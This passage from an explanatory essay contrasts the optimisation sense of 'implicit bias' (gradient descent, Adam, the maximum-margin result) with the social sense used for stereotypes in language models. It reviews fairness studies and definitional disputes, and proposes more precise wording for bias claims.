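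### One equation with two unknowns

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its only training example requires x + 2y = 5. The settings (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit perfectly, and so do infinitely many others. The objective is the squared error, which is zero for every one of them:

L = (x + 2y − 5)²

Gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the error, in the direction that reduces it. The slope is 2(x + 2y − 5) for x and 4(x + 2y − 5) for y. The second is always twice the first, so y always changes by twice as much as x. If both weights start at zero, they never leave the line y = 2x. These are the first steps when each change is 0.05 times the slope:

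| Step | x | y | x + 2y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.75 | 4.375 |
| Limit | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The line y = 2x meets the line of solutions at a right angle at (1, 2), so (1, 2) is the solution closest to zero. It therefore has the smallest norm, √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24, compared with 3.16 for (3, 1). The objective doesn't include the norm, and the result follows entirely from the starting point and the direction of the steps. Starting from (3, 0), the same procedure would end at (3.4, 0.8), the solution closest to that point. Vardi gives the general rule that gradient descent for linear regression reaches the zero-error solution nearest to where it started.

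A different algorithm can reach a different solution from the same data, objective and starting point. Adam, which is widely used to train language models, divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large its recent slopes have been. Here that cancels the factor of two, so x and y change by equal amounts. With small enough steps, Adam goes from zero to about (1.67, 1.67), the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible.

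### The widest gap between two classes

Classification differs because there may be no finite solution. Logistic regression multiplies each of an example's features by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and converts the score into a probability. The data are linearly separable if some set of weights gives every positive example a score above zero and every negative example a score below zero. Doubling those weights makes every prediction more confident and reduces the error further, so the weights keep growing during training. The model's classifications depend only on the direction of the weights, meaning their sizes relative to one another.

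Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. They showed that after t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, and ρ(t) grows too slowly to affect the final direction.

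This happens because an example's influence on the weights shrinks exponentially as its score grows. Take two correctly classified positive examples with scores of 2 and 4. The first has e² (about 7) times as much influence as the second. Once the weights are ten times as large, the scores are 20 and 40, and the ratio is e²⁰, or about 485 million. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary have much influence, and training moves the boundary away from them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this to the minimum norm in regression, since both pick out one solution from infinitely many.

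Convergence is very slow. The distance from the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this explains why a model can keep improving on new data long after it has stopped making training errors. A real training run may therefore end well short of the limit in the theorem.

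### What researchers have proved about deep networks

The results for deep networks are weaker. Vardi describes work by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky on homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by a number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Some simple networks have this property, but ResNets, a common type of image model, do not. If gradient descent with infinitely small steps makes the error of a homogeneous network low enough, the direction of its weights converges to a point that meets certain necessary conditions for the maximum margin but may not have the maximum margin.

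Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend these results to two optimisers that developers now use, Adam and the newer Muon. If the learning rate (the size of the steps) falls quickly enough during training, both are biased towards a large margin, but the relevant measure of the weights' size differs between them, so they can favour different solutions.

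*Watch Your Step* (2026), by the same two researchers, shows how much this depends on the learning rate when Adam trains deep linear networks, which have several layers but can compute only linear functions. When such a network has more than two layers and the learning rate stays constant, no single margin of the usual kind describes what Adam favours, and the final direction can depend on the initial weights. A description of Adam's implicit bias therefore needs to include the training settings.

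All these theorems concern models that can fit their training data perfectly. They are a poor guide to language models, which can't predict every next word of the text they learn from.

### Inductive bias and statistical bias

Inductive bias is a broader term for everything that leads a learning system to generalise in one way when the data allow several, including the type of model, any explicit penalties and the training algorithm. The implicit bias of gradient descent is the part that comes from the algorithm. Inductive bias can also come from the model's design. For example, many image models apply the same pattern detectors to every part of a picture, which makes it easier to recognise a cat wherever it appears.

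Statistical bias, or systematic error, also depends on the true values. In the equation above, gradient descent started from zero always gives (1, 2). The algorithm's implicit bias is the same whatever the true values are, but its estimate is wrong in the same way every time if they are 3 and 1, and has no error if they are 1 and 2.

### When the simple solution fails a minority

The technical sense does matter for fairness, because training often leads to solutions that rely on simple features, a tendency called simplicity bias. If a simple feature gives the right answer for most people but not for a minority, a model that relies on it can do well on average but badly on the minority.

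Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained models to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Most of the blond people were women, so gender was a useful but unreliable clue. The researchers gave small groups extra weight in training and then measured the error rate for the group on which each model did worst. That error rate was 25.6% for the smallest model and over 60% for large models that made no training errors, which did worst on blond men.

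A large model can fit the photographs by learning to recognise hair colour and memorising those where it is hard to judge, or by using gender and memorising the exceptions, such as blond men. If hair colour is hard to judge in 100 photographs and only 20 show blond men, the second solution requires less memorising. Sagawa and colleagues argue that large models tend to learn the second solution for this reason. In their simulations, increasing model size no longer hurt accuracy on the worst-off group when all the groups were equally large.

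The equation helps explain why the extra weight didn't solve the problem. Counting the example ten times would make gradient descent move faster, but it would still end at (1, 2). More generally, if a linear model can fit every example, weighting some more heavily does not change which perfect solution gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero, but removing some can. Sagawa and colleagues found that discarding much of the majority data worked better than giving the minority data extra weight.

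Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, tested whether the choice of optimiser matters. They compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. These are the accuracies for the worst-off group in four standard datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Mentions of gender, race or religion | 43.7% | 69.6% |
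| MultiNLI | Decide how two sentences relate | Negation words | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| CelebA | Recognise blond hair | Gender | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from land birds | Background | 72.0% | 73.4% |

The differences for the two image datasets are smaller than the variation between runs. The largest difference, for toxic comments, is hard to interpret because SGD's average accuracy across groups was also 11 points lower. SGD may have trained that model poorly, especially since the researchers tried only one learning rate for it. The sentence task is better evidence because the average accuracies were within two points of each other, while the worst-group accuracies differed by 13.

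A smaller experiment isolates the cause better. Vasudeva and colleagues put a red patch on pictures of the digit 0 and a green one on pictures of 1 and 2, then swapped the colours for the test. The model trained with Adam got 86% right and the one trained with SGD got 66.6%, so the Adam model relied less on the patch.

Adam is not always fairer than SGD. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports smaller accuracy gaps with SGD than with Adam on CelebA, although Adam did better on a set of skin images. By contrast, *Some Optimizers are More Equal* (2025) finds that in a simplified mathematical setting, RMSProp, a relative of Adam, is more likely than SGD to reach a fairer solution.

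Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, offer a reason for such disagreements. They added a pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, with its position indicating the correct label, then tested the models on images without the pixel. SGD did better than Muon when the pixel was faint, because it learned the digit's shape first, but when the pixel was bright, SGD learned the pixel first and did worse. Gradient descent tends to learn the strongest feature first, whether or not it is the right one, while Muon learns several at once. However, *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) finds that small batches make a simplified version of Muon learn stronger features first too.

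Simplicity bias can also widen a gap when no misleading clue is present and every group is equally large. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, first trained a separate model on each of two groups and measured the difference in accuracy. They then trained one model on both groups and measured it again. The amplification factor is

k = gap with joint training / gap with separate training

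In artificial tasks built from pairs of image categories, k was 1.19 for a ResNet, so a gap of 10 points would become about 12. For LeNet, an older and simpler network, k was 0.84, but the simpler models were also less accurate overall.

Bell and Sagun then trained a ResNet to estimate age from photographs of faces, with equal numbers and the same age distribution for each race. The race labels were annotators' guesses. The model was least accurate for faces labelled Black, and in all but one comparison with another group, the gap was wider than when each group had its own model. The gaps narrowed when the training data had about 1.6 times as many photographs of Black people as of each other group. A developer may therefore need to give a group more than an equal share of the data.

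Like the program in Johnson's example that judges computer skills from age, these models can disadvantage a group without containing a stereotype about it.

### How to tell which sense a paper uses

The quickest way to tell the two senses apart is to check what has the bias. In the technical sense it is a training algorithm, as in "the implicit bias of Adam", whereas in the social sense it is a person or a finished model, and the bias concerns a group of people. Another check is to substitute "implicit regularisation", a common synonym for the technical sense. "The implicit regularisation of gradient descent" makes sense, but "implicit regularisation against older applicants" does not.

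| Clue | Training algorithm | Social bias |
|---|---|---|
| Typical vocabulary | Margin, norm, convergence, separable data | Stereotype, attitude, association, discrimination |
| Typical evidence | A proof, or a comparison of optimisers | An IAT, a word association prompt, or a changed name |
| What "implicit" contrasts with | A penalty written into the objective | A bias that a person or model openly states |

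A paper's title can mislead readers about which sense of "implicit bias" it uses. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (2026) is about how neural networks train, though its title could belong to a psychology paper. *Bias in Evaluation Processes* (2023) has "optimization" in its subtitle, but it models how evaluators treat social groups and draws on the psychology of implicit bias. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) also uses the social sense, which it introduces through psychology and the IAT. Searching only for "implicit bias" will also miss relevant work, since Bell and Sagun write about "simplicity bias" and Sagawa and colleagues about "inductive bias".

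## Should the term be used for machines?

Context usually shows whether "implicit bias" refers to a training algorithm or to stereotypes. Context is less helpful for telling what a paper on stereotypes means by the phrase, because papers that measure quite different things use it and cite the same psychologists. Researchers could define the phrase more carefully or replace it.

### The case for the term

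The argument for using the term runs like this:

1. Language models pass direct tests of bias.
2. The same models do worse on indirect tests.
3. Their failures resemble human stereotypes.
4. Psychologists already have a name for this pattern in people, and methods for studying it.
5. So researchers who study models should adopt both the name and the methods.

The evidence for the first premise is weaker than it looks. GPT-4's most striking pass was its 98% on the Bias Benchmark for QA, and accuracy on that benchmark is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that ranks high on one should tend to rank high on the other, but the correlations between bias benchmarks were often near or below zero.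 Accuracy on the Bias Benchmark for QA was more closely related to tests of reasoning than to other tests of bias; the average absolute correlation was 0.15 higher for reasoning (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

For example, a question like those in the benchmark might say that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then ask who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, so a high score partly reflects careful reading. General ability probably raises scores on many benchmarks at once, and Desai and colleagues did not adjust for that. The benchmark may therefore still detect some bias, but a score of 98% is limited evidence that a model is unbiased.

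GPT-4 rejected openly sexist statements, which still supports a narrower version of the first premise, that models reject blatant stereotypes. The evidence for the second premise is strong for gender but weaker for race, where the highest scores came from words that are also colours. The third premise holds for word tests but not for many hiring experiments, in which recent models slightly favoured women and minority applicants.

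Even if all four premises were true, they would support borrowing psychology's methods more than borrowing the term. Bai and colleagues had models choose between two people because psychologists had found that such comparisons reveal more bias than separate judgements do. This method would work equally well if the bias were called something else.

### Six definitions

Researchers disagree about what makes a bias implicit:

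| Source | A bias is implicit if... |
|---|---|
| *Implicit Bias in LLMs* | it is "subtle, unconscious, and automatic" |
| Bai and colleagues | researchers measure it indirectly |
| Apsel and Jones | it consists of automatic mental associations (their definition for people) |
| Zhao and colleagues | the person or model does not recognise it |
| Vedula and colleagues | a cue implies the group without naming it |
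| Johnson | the system follows a stereotype that it does not represent |

These definitions conflict even in simple cases. When GPT-4 sorts words under "black" and "white", the bias is implicit under Bai and colleagues' definition because the test is indirect, but explicit under Vedula and colleagues' definition because the prompt names the groups. Under Zhao and colleagues' definition, whether the bias counts as implicit can depend on the follow-up question. GPT-4 mostly failed to flag the bias when Bai and colleagues asked it to moderate its own answers, but ChatGPT identified a stereotype in a similar answer when a researcher asked whether it could be wrong.

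*Implicit Bias in LLMs*, a survey by Xinru Lin and Luyang Li, applies the term to word associations, generated text and decisions. These are all outputs, and outputs cannot establish that a bias is unconscious. In one of the survey's examples, a prompt tells a model to adopt the identity of a physically disabled person and solve a maths problem. The model replies, "As a physically-disabled person, I am unable to perform mathematical calculations." The prompt names the group and the reply states the stereotype outright, so about the only sense in which the bias is implicit is that the prompt did not ask for an opinion of disabled people.

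Lin and Li also contrast "Women are weak", which they call explicit, with "women cry", which they call implicit because the reader has to infer the weakness. In this additional sense, "implicit" refers to what a sentence leaves unsaid.

Bai and colleagues define the term much more narrowly, but they don't keep to their definition. In their discussion, they call implicit bias "a method for indirectly measuring associative concepts", which taken literally makes the bias a method. In their abstract, they write that models "still harbor implicit biases", which puts the bias inside the model. Greenwald and Banaji admitted to similar lapses in psychology.

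### "Bias" was already vague

Deleting "implicit" would not make such claims precise, because "bias" is also used for many different things. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that the word covered a wide range of system behaviour. Researchers used "racial bias" both for word embeddings that place Black names near unpleasant words and for toxicity detectors that flag African American English. The embeddings may harm people mentioned in a text, while the detectors harm people who write it.

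Of the 146 papers, 23 gave a vague reason for the work or none. Thirty cited the unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, such as credit and jobs, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to justify their work by its supposed relevance to tasks such as résumé screening, without measuring any effect on those tasks.

Blodgett and colleagues also complained that most techniques made no use of research outside computer science. They made an exception for work on stereotyping, including the Word Embedding Association Test, because it draws on the IAT. So the link to psychology has improved some of this research, regardless of its effect on terminology.

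A later audit by Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023), *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, examined 90 bias tests from 77 papers and found similar gaps. In 11% of the tests it was unclear what bias the researchers were studying, and in 22% it was unclear how a good model should behave. One test has a model fill in the missing country in a sentence about where pirates come from, and counts the model as biased if it prefers some countries, such as Somalia, to others, such as Austria. Austria has no coast, and a researcher might want the model either to ignore that fact or to reflect it without exaggeration, so a score means little until the researcher has decided which.

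The problem extends beyond research on bias. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only about half of the articles discussed whether their benchmark was valid. These reviews suggest that a new label will help little if researchers don't define the harm and the desired behaviour. None of the reviews counted uses of "implicit", so they don't show that it causes more confusion than other terms.

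### What the word suggests

Calling a bias implicit suggests that it lies behind the model's answers, as an attitude might lie behind a person's words. But if both kinds of test draw on the same learned associations, as Oldenhof and colleagues suggest, the model need not have a hidden bias separate from the one in its answers.

The term also brings with it claims that psychologists dispute. In their survey, Lin and Li write that implicit bias influences behaviour more strongly than explicit bias. Corneille and Gawronski argue the opposite about people, and Abdullah X found no reliable link between associations and decisions in models. A developer who accepted Lin and Li's claim could spend too much effort on word associations and too little on the model's decisions.

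Another objection is that the term makes a company's choices look like the machine's psychology. Describing a model as having an implicit bias leaves out the people who selected its training data, decided what it should predict and released it after particular tests.

There is good evidence that the phrase softens judgements of people. Onyeador, Daumeyer and colleagues (2019) found that people who attribute discrimination to implicit rather than explicit bias hold its perpetrators less accountable. In some circumstances they also care less about the bias and are less likely to support efforts to reduce it. Daumeyer, Onyeador and Richeson (2020) found the same drop in accountability for gender discrimination in four studies, among both men and women.

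It is less clear whether the phrase would also protect a company. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, participants assigned more responsibility to an AI system when the researchers described it as an artist than as an artist's tool. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose medical advice put people in hospital. One version described the program as an agent that "made an error", and the other described it as the company's instrument.

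Petersen and Almor report that the agent wording led students to hold the company less responsible, and led those with little experience of AI to hold the program more responsible. These results come from a statistical model that accounted for experience, and the plain averages hardly differed. On a scale from 1 to 100, students rated the program's responsibility at 49.9 on average with the agent wording and 49.1 with the other wording. They rated the company's at 72.1 and 69.3, a slight difference in the opposite direction to the reported effect. The study is therefore weak evidence that wording shifts blame away from companies, and neither experiment used the phrase "implicit bias". The worry is reasonable, but someone needs to test it with a biased model and that phrase.

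### The proposal to abandon it in psychology

Some psychologists want to drop the term for people too. In *Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures*, Gawronski and colleagues tried to keep the term by defining it as an unconscious effect of social cues. Corneille and Béna (2022), in *The “implicit bias” wording is a relic*, agree that this effect deserves study but doubt that researchers will ever settle on what counts as implicit bias. They found that even recent definitions differ on whether the influence comes from a social cue or an attitude, and on whether people must be unaware of it or a lack of intention is enough.

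They reject the indirect, automatic and associative senses for much the same reasons as Corneille and Hütter, and those reasons also apply to machines. For example, "associative" doesn't distinguish indirect tests from direct ones, because a language model uses learned associations to answer both.

Corneille and Béna also suspect that the labels mislead researchers. In 1963, Tajfel and Wilkes suggested that dividing a continuous range into two labelled categories makes people exaggerate the differences between the categories and the similarities within them. Psychologists may therefore see implicit tests as more similar to each other, and more different from questionnaires, than they are. Research on models carries the same risk, because a word list and a hiring decision may have little in common besides the label "implicit".

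Corneille and Béna also worry that attention to implicit bias makes open discrimination look like a thing of the past. Developers could similarly overlook explicit bias in models if they assume that alignment training has dealt with it. Oldenhof and colleagues did not need an indirect test to find that most of the models they tested openly linked Straattaal, the Dutch street language, to lower social class. The models' ratings for Straattaal differed from those for standard Dutch by more than 40 points on a 100-point scale.

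Corneille and Béna propose replacing "implicit bias" with "unconscious social categorization effect". This would be a poor choice for machines, since nobody can check whether an effect in a machine is unconscious. However, they designed the phrase so that researchers can change the adjective. "Uncontrolled social categorization effect" could describe the hiring bias that persisted when Karvonen and Marks told models not to discriminate.

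Their advice on method applies to machines more easily than their vocabulary does. They recommend comparing a direct test with an indirect one by using two versions of the same task that differ only in the feature of interest. Payne, Burkley and Stokes did this in 2008 by showing people the same photographs and images and asking some to rate the photographs and others to ignore them. Sun and colleagues took similar care with their prompts for Llama 3, but many comparisons of models are made with less care.

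### What defenders can say

The comparison with people has produced useful research because it leads to predictions that experiments can disprove. For example, it led Apsel and Jones to predict that reasoning would weaken learned associations in general, but their second experiment contradicted this.

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, accept that comparing language models with people has led to advances, such as prompting models to reason step by step, but argue that researchers rely on these comparisons too much. They used a language model to check whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of terms such as "the model" in computer science abstracts. Among papers on large language models, the share of abstracts with at least one such humanlike sentence rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December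 2024. The measure is crude, since a sentence can sound humanlike without misleading anyone.

Ibrahim and Cheng recommend using both humanlike and other approaches, which seems right for bias. The automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues, for example, doesn't start from a human test, so it can find preferences that a researcher looking only for familiar stereotypes might not expect.

Defenders can also point out that careful researchers disclaim any view about consciousness. Bai and colleagues do so clearly, and they warn against comparing their scores directly with human IAT scores. But a disclaimer near the end of a paper is less prominent than the wording of the abstract, and readers who know the term from diversity training will probably take it to mean "unconscious". The paper's published title is a better safeguard because it refers only to "biased associations", whereas the title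 of the 2024 version referred to measuring "implicit bias".

The most practical defence of the term is that people recognise it. Corneille and Béna found more than three million Google results for the phrase, and research groups and websites have "implicit" in their names. Replication Index, which disputes that prejudice is unconscious, still accepts "implicit bias" in communication with the public, provided that writers explain that it doesn't mean "unconscious". Needing that explanation weakens the case for using a term because it is familiar, and a plain description such as "The model tends to give the management job to the man" doesn't need one.

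The term's familiarity helps people find research, because those who search for "implicit bias" may miss a paper that never mentions it. Oldenhof and colleagues keep the established terms to align with earlier work, although they argue that "indirect" describes the test better. Researchers could keep most of the term's benefits by using it as a keyword and stating their findings in more specific words.

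### One claim in four versions

Suppose a company tests a model that screens job applications and reports that it "has an implicit bias against women". Here are four more specific claims that the company might mean:

| Wording | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Indirectly elicited | The model rejects the statement that women are worse managers, but recommends men over equally qualified women | A direct question and a decision task that match as closely as possible, with many repetitions |
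| Covert | The model disadvantages women more when an application implies their gender than when it states it | The same applications with gender stated and implied |
| Association | The model links men's names with careers and women's names with home | A word test with several sets of names and attributes |
| Unreported | Changing a man's name to a woman's lowers the chance of a recommendation, and the written reasoning doesn't cite gender | Pairs of applications that differ only in the name, and a check of the reasoning |

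A single model could fit some of these descriptions and not others. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 pairs of applications, the model recommends only the man in 90 pairs and only the woman in 40. Chance would very rarely produce this gap of five percentage points. Gender appears in the reasoning for only three of the 130 pairs where the decisions differ, so the bias is mostly unreported. The model also rejects the statement that women are worse managers, so a bias appears in the indirect task but not in the direct answer.

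The gap is the same when the applications state each person's gender, so the bias is not covert in the table's sense. The word test finds no association, because the model divides career and home words evenly between men's and women's names. Calling this "implicit bias" would hide the difference between these results. Given these results, the developer would be unlikely to reduce the gap by removing gendered associations from word lists.

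Each replacement has drawbacks. "Indirectly elicited" is clumsy, and it describes the test more than the bias. "Covert", which Hofmann and colleagues use for the stereotypes that dialect triggers, can suggest that someone is deliberately hiding the bias. "Association" is the most modest word and the easiest to justify, but readers may assume that an association affects decisions. "Unreported" applies only to models that explain their answers, and it may suggest that the model could have reported the bias.

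None of the four claims specifies the harm or how the company wants the model to behave, information that Blodgett and colleagues often found missing. The company could add that qualified women are losing interviews, and that the model should make the same recommendation for both applications in a pair. It could also name itself as the developer that chose the training data and released the model.
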